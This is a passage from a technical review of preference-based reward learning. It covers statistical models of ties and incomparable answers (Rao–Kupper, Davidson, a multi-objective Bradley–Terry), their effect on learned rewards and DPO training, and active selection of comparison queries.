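The model trained with ties did better with a reversed correlation than with none, possibly because it still gave the spurious details a small weight. Reversing the correlation would then make every quality advantage look somewhat smaller but rarely overturn it, while with no correlation the details vary at random and can overturn narrow advantages.

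The main limitation is that someone has to supply the ties. In the hotel test, the authors knew which details were spurious and could build pairs that differed in them. Near-ties were good enough, but the theory provides no way to find them in real data, and the authors describe automatic construction as an open problem. They have not yet tested the method on natural human preferences, where quality and style are hard to separate.

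Some ties are also much more useful than others. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues calculate how much each tie should reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. As the slope formula implies, a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. A few ties can even make things worse. Suppose a model scores answers too high for being long and too low for having bullet points, and long answers usually have bullet points. The two errors partly cancel, so a tie that corrects only the second makes the model overrate long answers even more.

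If analysing the model's internals requires too many resources, the authors recommend choosing the ties with the largest learned gaps. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a gap of 2 gives about 76 times the expected benefit of a gap of 0.2. In their tests on linear models, neural networks and language models, ties selected this way reduced spurious reliance about as much as a larger number of random ones.

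Neither paper tested recordings of behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model for robot walking. A tie between long, slow strides and short, quick ones at the same walking speed should reduce the weight on stride length. A tie between two nearly identical clips should change little, because their features, and so their learned rewards, are almost the same. If the teacher calls a tie only because a dragging leg was out of view, recording an even split reduces the weight on leg dragging, even though it matters.

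## Probability models that include a tie

Dropped queries and even splits are workarounds for a formula that does not allow ties. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of the answers A and B always add up to 1, so the predicted chance that the teacher will call two segments equal is zero, even if they have the same reward.

Judges in comparison experiments often had no preference, so by 1970 statisticians had developed models that include ties. Glenn and David (1960), Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) all illustrated their models with data from the same study of 30 secretaries, according to Agresti (1992). The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models extend Bradley–Terry, and researchers now use them to train language models.

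### A threshold or a geometric mean

Rao and Kupper assumed that ties come from limited perception. In terms of rewards, the teacher perceives the true gap d plus a random error, and only notices differences larger than a threshold α. If the perceived gap is above α, the teacher picks A. If it is below −α, the teacher picks B. Anything in between is a tie. Let the error follow the logistic distribution, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and write θ for e^α. The probabilities are then

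P(A preferred) = σ(d − α) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^d / ((e^d + θ)(1 + θe^d))

With a threshold of zero, θ is 1 and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson started from a rule about odds, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Call e^reward the strength of a segment. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A against B equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson wanted this to stay true when ties are possible, which it does not in Rao and Kupper's model. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths (the square root of their product). This gives

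P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / S

P(B preferred) = e^(−d/2) / S

P(tie) = ν / S, where S = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν

Here ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry. Papers scale ν differently. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes both models among its methods for ranking language models, and uses ν where Chen and colleagues use 2ν.

When two segments are equally good, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao–Kupper and ν/(2 + ν) under Davidson. Both are one third if θ = 2 and ν = 1, so these values allow a fair comparison:

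| True gap | Ties under Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) | Ties under Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 7% | 18% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 5% |

In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 4, the model predicts a tie about seven times as often as an answer for the worse segment. That is hard to explain by a teacher failing to see the difference, but a teacher who is reluctant to choose could answer this way. Kadokawa's participants never pressed "can't decide" on the most different pairs, which looks more like a threshold, though five people are too few to settle the matter.

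### What plain Bradley–Terry makes of the answers

Suppose a teacher follows one of these models and judges the same pair of behaviours, A and B, a very large number of times. If the learner fits plain Bradley–Terry to the answers, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's score to B's. A behaviour's score is its number of wins if the learner drops ties, or its wins plus half the ties if the learner splits them evenly.

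Under Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes labels but does not distort the fitted gap. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists the relevant property, which is that when the answer is not a tie, A wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The ratio of A's wins to B's is therefore e^d, so the fitted gap is still d.

Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties gives

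fitted gap = d + log[(1 + θe^d) / (θ + e^d)]

When A is better, the extra term is positive and approaches log θ as the gap grows. The fitted gap is too large because the teacher picks the worse segment only if its error pushes the perceived gap below −α. Smaller errors produce ties, which the learner discards, so the remaining answers make the teacher look more reliable than it is.

Even splits have the opposite effect. Under Davidson's model, the result is

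fitted gap = log[(e^(d/2) + ν/2) / (e^(−d/2) + ν/2)]

For Rao–Kupper, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive

fitted gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)]. That limit is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

With a true gap of 1, the numbers work out as follows:

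| | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher picks A | 57.6% | 50.6% |
| Teacher calls a tie | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| Teacher picks B | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Fitted gap, ties dropped | log(57.6/15.5) = 1.31 | log(50.6/18.6) = 1.00 |
| Fitted gap, even splits | log(71.0/29.0) = 0.90 | log(66.0/34.0) = 0.66 |

The last row also applies to data collected without a tie button. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that a teacher who sees a tie but has to choose will pick at random. Each side then gets half of the hidden ties on average, just as it does when ties are split evenly. If that assumption holds, ordinary forced-choice data also make reward gaps look too small.

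Splitting ties evenly is unbiased under some models of the teacher, however. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) assumes that labels are right on average, so that A's share of wins plus half the ties equals the Bradley–Terry probability. Even splits then recover the true gap. At a gap of 1, A's wins plus half the ties come to 73.1% under this assumption, compared with 71.0% under Rao–Kupper and 66.0% under Davidson. The right way to handle ties therefore depends on how a particular teacher decides to call a tie.

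### When the distortion affects the policy

Given enough answers on a pair of segments, none of these errors reverses their order. Firth and colleagues describe a stronger result for a tournament in which every item meets every other equally often. Whatever the value of ν, the fitted Davidson model ranks the items in the same order as a league table with 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie. Plain Bradley–Terry with ties split evenly also gives this order. But an agent's queries rarely form a balanced tournament, and the agent also needs to know how much better one behaviour is than another.

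For small gaps, the distortion is just a change of scale. If t is the chance of a tie between equally good segments, the fitted gap is roughly the true gap multiplied by

- 1 + t under Rao–Kupper with ties dropped,
- 1 − t² under Rao–Kupper with even splits,
- 1 − t under Davidson with even splits.

When t is one third, the factors are 1.33, 0.89 and 0.67. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, and Christiano's group rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread anyway.

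The scale of the rewards matters when training balances them against something else. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Shrinking the rewards to two thirds of their proper size has the same effect as making the penalty 1.5 times as strong. A developer who tunes the penalty by trial and error may correct for this without noticing.

Large gaps do not all change by the same factor. Suppose that one policy always produces behaviour worth 2 more than a baseline, and another produces behaviour worth 4 more with probability p and matches the baseline otherwise. The second is better if p is above 50%. If the reward model learned exactly the distorted gap between each behaviour and the baseline, the break-even point would be 54% under Rao–Kupper with ties dropped, 48% with even splits, and 52% under Davidson with even splits, so the choice of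 policy would change only when p is close to 50%.

A more serious problem arises when the teacher finds some features harder to judge than others. Suppose that equally good walks tie a third of the time when they differ only in speed, but two thirds of the time when they differ only in posture. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties multiplies small reward gaps due to speed by 1.33 and those due to posture by 1.67, so the learned reward overvalues posture by 25% relative to speed. Splitting ties evenly multiplies these gaps by 0.89 and 0.56, which undervalues posture by more than a third. Rescaling the whole reward cannot fix this, and the agent may learn a different walk.

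### Direct preference optimisation with ties

Most tests of these models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method on which tie training is based. DPO uses an implicit reward computed from the language model itself and scaled by a constant β. Either tie model can replace Bradley–Terry in the DPO loss.

Each ordinary answer adds minus the logarithm of its win probability to the loss, and each tie adds minus the logarithm of the tie probability. A tie still pulls the learned gap towards zero, but how strongly depends on the model. At a learned gap of 2, the slope of the tie's loss is 0.72 for Rao–Kupper with θ = 2 and 0.29 for Davidson with ν = 1, compared with 0.38 when the tie is counted as half a win for each behaviour.

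Chen and colleagues tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs. For summaries of online posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then for each post treated the pair with the smallest learned gap as a tie.

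Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered quality. The two tie-aware versions avoided this loss and roughly matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the ties helped them stay closer to the reference model.

The benefit was clearer in the learned rewards. Chen and colleagues checked whether the models could tell clear pairs from ties among 7,960 new pairs of translations, half of each kind. These results are for β = 0.1, with the Rao–Kupper formula deciding whether a learned gap counted as a tie:

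| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | Standard deviation of learned gaps on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties included | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, ties included | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A model trained without ties often rated one of two equally good translations well above the other. The Davidson version, using its own formula to classify pairs, correctly identified 79.6% of pairs with a clear winner and 67.9% of ties.

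The comparison was somewhat unfair to ordinary DPO, because Chen and colleagues counted the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner of each tie instead of using an even-split label. The experiment therefore shows that a tie model is better than a forced choice on close pairs, but not whether it is better than an even-split label. The experiment also used a single random seed, and no person labelled any of the ties.

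### Results that may not come from the ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu also had no ties labelled by people, so they used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to find ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553. The researchers then trained small models on mixtures with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO or the Rao–Kupper version with θ = 5. The language model that had not labelled the ties judged the results. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and did best when every training pair was a tie.

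That last result shows only that leaving the model unchanged was better than training it on arbitrary winners. In standard DPO, the model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every learned gap starts at zero and ties have no effect. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model as it was.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for forced-choice data, which subtracts their bias term from the learned gap before it enters the Bradley–Terry loss. With θ = 5, the correction raised a small model's accuracy on test pairs from 53% to 60%, and a larger model trained with it beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of decided comparisons. These gains are puzzling because the bias term is negative whenever the gap is positive. Subtracting it makes the adjusted gap larger than the learned one, so the loss reaches its minimum at an even smaller learned gap. If they ran the procedure as described,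 it should have made the shrinkage worse, and the improvement probably has another cause.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, which stands for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, trained larger models with the Rao–Kupper loss. They took 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with quality scores from GPT-4, and called two answers tied if their scores were equal. They varied the share of ties from 0% to 30% and compared TODO with ordinary DPO on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10, the results were:

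| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but its score for Mistral was highest with no ties and fell with each increase in the share of ties. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in subtracting α from the gap before applying the logistic function, which pushes the two answers' rewards further apart. This subtraction must therefore explain TODO's advantage in the first row. Llama 3, however, benefited from a moderate number of ties.

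On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, going from no ties to 20% also raised Mistral's average with TODO only slightly, from 71.0 to 71.2. The same change raised its average with ordinary DPO from 66.2 to 70.8, even though DPO had to treat one answer in each tie as the winner. Mistral averaged 69.3 before the training, so DPO without ties had made it worse, and the ties may have helped by limiting the damage.

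The best evidence for ties came from human judgements on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on a sample in which 17% of the pairs were ties and tested how often it predicted people's clear preferences. Including ties raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% but lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%, and the best result was 77.8%, from another method, SimPO, trained without ties. If each test set had 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback one did, each figure has a sampling error of about 1 percentage point, so most of these differences are small.

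### Reward models that predict ties

Researchers have also used Rao–Kupper to train separate reward models. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for AI-generated videos trained on people's choices, including ties. With plain Bradley–Terry, the model learned sizeable score gaps for many tied pairs. With Rao–Kupper and θ = 5, the gaps for tied pairs clustered near zero, while those for clear wins stayed large. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss, also with θ = 5, in a system for fast video generation.

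*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Rao–Kupper strengths as rewards for reinforcement learning. A language model writes several moral arguments, which are compared in a tournament that allows ties. Each argument's reward is its fitted strength minus a penalty for length. An argument that wins every match would have an infinite best-fitting strength, so the method pulls all strengths towards a neutral value.

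*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) extends the three possible answers to graded preferences and trains reward models on them. On a standard test, its model made 282 errors, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry trained on the same data. When its model ranked a pair wrongly, the gap between the two learned rewards averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 2.5. For plain Bradley–Terry, the average was 3.83 and some gaps were as large as 20. The lower error count is solid evidence of a better ranking. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because a model whose rewards are all on a smaller scale would also have smaller gaps.

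### Can one threshold fit every teacher and task?

All of the preference-training methods above that use Rao–Kupper or Davidson set a single tie parameter for the whole dataset, usually by hand. The chosen values imply very different tie rates for equally good items. Setting θ = 5 gives 67%, Chen and colleagues chose values that give 50%, and the main experiments in *TODO* used α = 0.5, which gives 24%. A single parameter also ignores that teachers differ in eyesight and patience, and that the same person may find speed easier to judge than posture.

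A wrong threshold can give a worse estimate than no threshold. Suppose the learner fits Rao–Kupper with θ fixed at 5 to the earlier teacher, which has θ = 2 and a true gap of 1. The model then predicts too many ties at the true gap, and only a larger gap can reduce that number. The best-fitting gap is 1.67, which is further from the truth than the plain Bradley–Terry estimates with ties dropped (1.31) or split (0.90).

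Guo and colleagues reply that the exact value matters little in practice. On their four datasets, test accuracy varied by less than 1 point as α went from 0.1 to 0.5, but training diverged on one dataset at α = 0.8 and on three at α = 1.2. Chen and colleagues trained successfully with α = 1.10, so the safe range probably depends on the data and the other training settings.

Another solution is to estimate the parameter from the answers, which is straightforward if the teacher can report ties. In Davidson's model, for example, the best-fitting ν makes the expected number of ties equal the number observed. Forced-choice data don't record ties, so the learner has to guess the parameter.

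The threshold can also vary from pair to pair. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares several models on chatbot contests. Rao–Kupper with a single threshold predicted wins reasonably well but was less accurate on ties, whereas a version with a separate threshold for each pair of chatbots closely matched both. The method builds these thresholds from a few factors per chatbot to avoid estimating hundreds of unrelated numbers. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) applies the same model to recommendation systems. Both papers rank a fixed list of competitors that are compared many times. A robot keeps producing new segments, so a reward model would need to predict the threshold from the segments themselves, or learn one for each teacher.

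*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* avoids a tie parameter. It keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss and converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, so that "slightly better" might become 0.7 and a tie 0.5. This works if the numbers are right on average, which they would not be for a teacher who follows Rao–Kupper or Davidson.

All these remedies treat a tie as a sign of similar value. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions this for chatbot ratings. In three datasets where 30% to 40% of the contests were draws, ignoring the draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. One likely reason is that a strong and a weak chatbot can both answer an easy question perfectly, in which case the draw reflects the question more than their abilities.

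The objection is weaker for reward models, which score individual answers or segments. Two perfect answers to an easy question are equally good, even if one chatbot is much better overall. But when a clip hides an important difference, tie models have the same weakness as even splits.

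## Abstaining because the criteria conflict

A teacher may be undecided between two segments because the criteria conflict, whereas tie models treat an undecided answer as a sign that the segments are about equally good. For example, a teacher might compare a fast but hunched robot with a slow but upright one. If the teacher has no fixed rate for trading speed against posture, the two are incomparable, and refusing to choose is the correct answer.

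A small change to one clip shows whether the teacher finds the two clips tied or incomparable. If they were tied, making the fast robot just noticeably faster must make it better than the upright robot. If the teacher still can't choose, the original clips were incomparable to the teacher, not equally good.

### Why a single reward leaves no room for this answer

A reward function gives every segment a single total, and any two totals are either equal or one is larger. A teacher who judged by a reward function could therefore rank the two segments in any pair or call them tied. Economists call this property completeness.

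The usual argument for summarising preferences in one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility number. But the theorem assumes completeness as one of those conditions, so it can't show that a rational person's preferences are complete.

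Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops completeness. Aumann thought it the most doubtful of the axioms because it describes real people inaccurately and is hard to accept even as a standard for ideal ones. Preferences without it can still be consistent, in the sense that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Consistent preferences that leave some pairs unordered are called a partial order.

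Several utility numbers can represent a partial order. For example, each clip can have separate scores for speed and posture. Clip A is better than clip B, or dominates it, only if A scores at least as high on both and strictly higher on one. Suppose that the fast robot scores (8, 3), the upright robot (4, 7) and a third robot (3, 3). The first two both dominate the third, but neither dominates the other. Raising the fast robot's speed score to 8.5 doesn't change these comparisons, which is how incomparable clips should behave. In a correction with the same title as the original paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the original theorems as stated. The theorem does hold when finitely many linear functions define the order, as they do with a fixed list of criteria.

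### The policy still has to act

Even if the teacher abstains, the robot has to walk with some speed and some posture, so its policy will settle the trade-off in practice. With the scores above, a weight of more than 50% on speed favours the fast robot, and a lower weight favours the upright one. Since the system needs a weight anyway, it could make the teacher choose and infer the weight from the answers.

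Incomplete preferences also seem to allow foolish behaviour. An agent with the improved fast walk could switch to the upright walk, which is no worse, and then to the original fast walk, which is no worse than the upright one. It would then have a strictly worse walk than the one it started with.

An agent can solve the second problem by picking one policy from the Pareto front and keeping to it. The front is the set of all Pareto optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy dominates. The agent will then never end up with the original fast walk, because the improved version dominates it.

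A teacher can accept either walk without ranking them, because choosing an option does not require believing that it is better than the alternatives. Someone still has to pick a walk, but abstaining changes who decides and when. A forced choice fixes the weights on the criteria during labelling, through answers that may depend on which clip played first. If the system learns the Pareto front instead, the user can look at the available walks and choose later.

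Some behavioural evidence supports letting people abstain. *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Bianconi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and three co-authors. In it, people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide. A model with incomplete preferences fitted their choices and deferrals together better than the standard model did.

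### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues let the teacher say that A is better, that B is better, that the two are equal or that they are incomparable. Each trajectory has d hidden totals, one for each objective, and the answer depends on the list of d gaps between A's totals and B's. They ask four things of any model of the teacher:

- If A is far better on every objective, "A is better" is the likeliest answer.
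- If A is far worse on every objective, "B is better" is the likeliest.
- If all the gaps are close to zero, "equal" is the likeliest.
- If the gaps are large and of the same size but differ in sign, "incomparable" is the likeliest.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score. Let s be the sum of the d gaps. Let D measure how much the gaps disagree: subtract the average gap from each one, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The scores are

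A is better: s/2

B is better: −s/2

Equal: α

Incomparable: γD + β

The probability of each answer is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four answers. With one objective, D is always zero, and removing the incomparable answer then reduces the formulas to Davidson's tie model with ν = e^α.

With two objectives, D is the difference between the two gaps divided by √2. Take α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. For gaps of 3 and −3, s is zero and D is √18, or 4.24. The four values of e^score are 1, 1, 1.65 and 69.6, so the probability of "incomparable" is 69.6/73.2, or 95%. Other pairs work the same way:

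| Gaps on the two objectives | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 21% | 21% | 34% | 24% |
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| (3, 0) | 30% | 2% | 11% | 57% |

The model's predictions are right in the first three rows but wrong in the last. There, A is much better on one objective and no worse on the other, so the objectives don't conflict, yet the model predicts that the teacher will call the pair incomparable more than half the time. This happens because D measures how unequal the gaps are, whether or not they have opposite signs.

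A smaller γ fixes this. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, β at or below zero and γ below 0.707, a clear preference for a dominating trajectory is always more likely than incomparability. At γ = 0.5, the last row becomes 48% for A and 31% for incomparable. The paper's first version, from July 2026, had no adjustable γ, and with two objectives its formulas were equivalent to setting γ = 2. The October revision added the parameter.

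No value of γ works for four or more objectives. For example, A dominates in a pair with gaps (2, 0, 0, 0), while the objectives conflict in a pair with gaps (1, 1, 1, −1). Both pairs have s = 2 and D = √3, so the model predicts the same answers for both.

Even with a suitable γ, the modelled teacher is less strict than the partial order described earlier. At γ = 0.5 and with large gaps, "A is better" becomes more likely than "incomparable" once A's advantage on one objective is about six times its disadvantage on the other. This seems realistic, since most people would accept a slight stoop for a much faster walk. But it means the teacher does roughly weigh one objective against the other, and abstains only when the advantage doesn't outweigh the disadvantage by enough.

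### Why the loss cannot be convex

The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the gap, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck above its lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their four conditions has a convex loss for every answer.

The difficulty appears along the line of pairs with gaps (t, −t), where "incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both far ends and "equal" the most likely in the middle. In the model above, the loss on an answer of "incomparable" is 0.05 at both (3, −3) and (−3, 3), but 1.54 at their midpoint, (0, 0). This loss is not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than the average of its two ends.

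A different formula would not help. Suppose that all four losses were convex along this line.

1. "Incomparable" keeps a substantial probability at both ends, so its loss stays bounded in both directions. A convex function can do that only if it is flat, so the probability is some constant c along the whole line.
2. In the middle, "equal" is likelier than c, so c must be less than one half.
3. Towards both ends, "equal" falls below c. A convex loss that rises in both directions rises without limit, so the probability of "equal" goes to zero at both ends.
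4. The two clear preferences must take up what "equal" gives up. With a convex loss, neither can gain at both ends, so each gains at one end and vanishes at the other.
5. At each end, one clear preference therefore has probability 1 − c. This is more than c, so "incomparable" is not the likeliest answer there, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Training may therefore stop at a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted answers. One part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, but another part does not and is proportional to how often the teacher says "incomparable".

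With two objectives, they show how to find the true minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems. This is mainly of theoretical interest, because the number of problems can grow like m^(k − 1) for m incomparable answers and k features. Their grid example has 25 features, so the number could grow like m^24.

In practice the problem may be mild. The July version reports training the model on a small grid world 100 times at each of several rates of incomparable answers. The final losses varied by about 0.1% of their average without such answers, and by about 3% when they made up 60% of the data.

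### What the answers reveal about the objectives

Under this model, the odds of "A is better" against "B is better" are e^s, as in a Bradley–Terry model of the summed objectives. As with Davidson's model, a learner that drops every undecided answer wastes labels but can still recover the sum, apart from a constant per step.

Recording undecided answers as even splits distorts the estimated sum of the gaps. Suppose γ = 0.5 and two pairs each have gaps that sum to 2. Plain Bradley–Terry, with both kinds of undecided answer recorded as even splits, fits a gap of 0.87 for the pair with gaps (1, 1) and 0.22 for the pair with gaps (5, −3). The second estimate is much further from the correct value of 2 because the teacher abstains more often when the objectives conflict.

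The incomparable answers add information about the separate objectives, and so about the Pareto front. How much of the front the learner can recover depends on the number of objectives:

- **Two objectives.** If the learner knows γ and has enough varied comparisons, it can recover both objectives, except for constants and for which one is which. Trying every weighting of the two then yields the same policies as the true objectives would. If the learner sets γ to twice its true value, the objectives look half as different as they are. The learned weightings then cover only true weights between 25% and 75%, so the policies are still Pareto optimal but the extremes are missing.
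- **Three objectives.** The learner can mix the objectives up. Gaps of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same s and the same D, so the answers can't distinguish a win on one objective from two wins and a loss. Policies found with nearly equal weights are still Pareto optimal. With more uneven weights, another policy may be better on all three objectives, by up to a quarter of the range of the widest-ranging objective.

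The learner always recovers the policy with the highest unweighted sum, whatever the number of objectives. This policy is a natural default because the teacher's clear preferences follow the sum. But it is only one point on the Pareto front, and the teacher would often decline to rank it above other points, so the teacher's answers don't determine a best policy.

### Simulated tests and missing human data

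In all of Drago and colleagues' experiments, a program that follows their own model gives the answers. The July version used three environments. In one, a simple control problem with a known Pareto front, the learned front dominated 86% of the volume of outcomes that the true front dominates with 1,000 comparisons, and 96% with 5,000. Both margins of error were above 20 percentage points.

They also compared their model with older ones on a five-by-five grid with three objectives: reach a target cell, reach the top row and avoid obstacles. They measured the distance between predicted and true answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Their model scored 0.04 and plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.61. Rao–Kupper scored 0.40 when trained without the incomparable answers and 0.46 when trained with them as ties. The large advantage was almost guaranteed, because the older models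 can't predict "incomparable" answers and the simulated teacher used their model's formula.

The October revision has only one illustrative experiment, on a similar grid with 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones. With three, part of the penalty for approaching obstacles was wrongly included in the rewards learned for the other two objectives, as the theory predicts. The revision leaves broader tests, including tests with mistaken teachers, to future work.

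The method also assumes that the learner knows how many objectives the teacher has in mind. The July version suggests that the learner can get a large enough number from the data, but this doesn't help much if the guarantees cover no more than three objectives. The learner could instead name the criteria and ask about each separately, such as which robot is faster and which is more upright. This takes more questions, but the learner doesn't have to guess the objectives from a one-word answer.

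Drago and colleagues also set aside abstention from confusion, such as when a clip hides a dragging leg. If a teacher reports such a pair as incomparable, training will tend to increase D for it, as if the objectives conflicted. The parameter β can account for some of these reports, because it sets how often the teacher says "incomparable" when there is no conflict. At the values in the table, the teacher does so for 22% of identical pairs.

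A real system would therefore need separate buttons for "equal", "each is better in some way" and "I can't tell". We know of no dataset in which people gave both of the first two answers, so it is still unclear how reliably people would use them.

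## Choosing pairs the teacher can tell apart

The learner also decides which pairs to show, and a good choice can prevent many ties, skips and guesses. The obvious strategy of asking about whatever the learner is least sure of tends to produce hard questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, given only that the ideal speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 2 or 8 metres per second is better would rule out half the range, and most people could answer. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 would also split the range at 5, but nobody could see the difference.

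### Volume removal and information gain

A popular criterion at the time was volume removal. The learner keeps many guesses about the reward function, weighted by how well they fit the answers so far, and picks the query that it expects to remove the most weight. With two possible answers, the expected amount is

volume removed = 1 − p_A² − p_B²

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all the guesses. This is largest, at 0.5, when both probabilities are one half. Two identical trajectories meet that condition exactly, because every guess predicts a coin flip. Bıyık and colleagues therefore prove that showing the teacher the same trajectory twice is an optimal query by this criterion, even though the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually stops at some other pair.

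They propose using information gain instead:

information gain = learner's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's uncertainty about the answer

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. A coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and a certain answer has 0. The learner's uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. To calculate the teacher's uncertainty, the learner treats each guess in turn as the true reward, works out how unsure the teacher would be, and averages the results.

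The table shows both criteria applied to the plate example, assuming that the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal speed and that the owner's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The last two rows are idealised cases.

| Query | Learner's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
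| 4.9 against 5.1 m/s | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 8 m/s | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Teacher is certain, learner has no idea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Teacher is certain, learner knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first four queries the same score. Information gain is about a hundred times higher for 2 and 8 than for 4.9 and 5.1. The last row shows that an easy question can be uninformative too.

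*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that a choice between two options can supply at most 1 bit of information. It applies information gain to more flexible reward functions than the weighted sums of features that Bıyık's group used, and proves that a pair of identical options is the worst possible query for these functions too. For neural networks, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) estimates information gain with an ensemble of reward models, treating each model as one guess at the reward function.

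Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that information gain can waste questions, because it aims to identify every parameter of the reward function even though many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour. Their alternative tries to learn only the differences between reward functions that matter, such as differences in how they rank behaviours. It beat information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

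### Tests with people and an "About Equal" button

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain with 15 people who watched a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and with 12 people who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method each came from. On all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among those questions, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot. On those two tasks, they then compared the behaviours the two learned rewards produced and preferred the one from information gain.

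The participants had to choose one of the two trajectories every time. To study a third answer, "About Equal", the researchers used 100 simulated users on four tasks. These users answered according to the Rao–Kupper model, with a threshold of 1 in most of the tests. At that threshold, a user answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when two trajectories are equally good.

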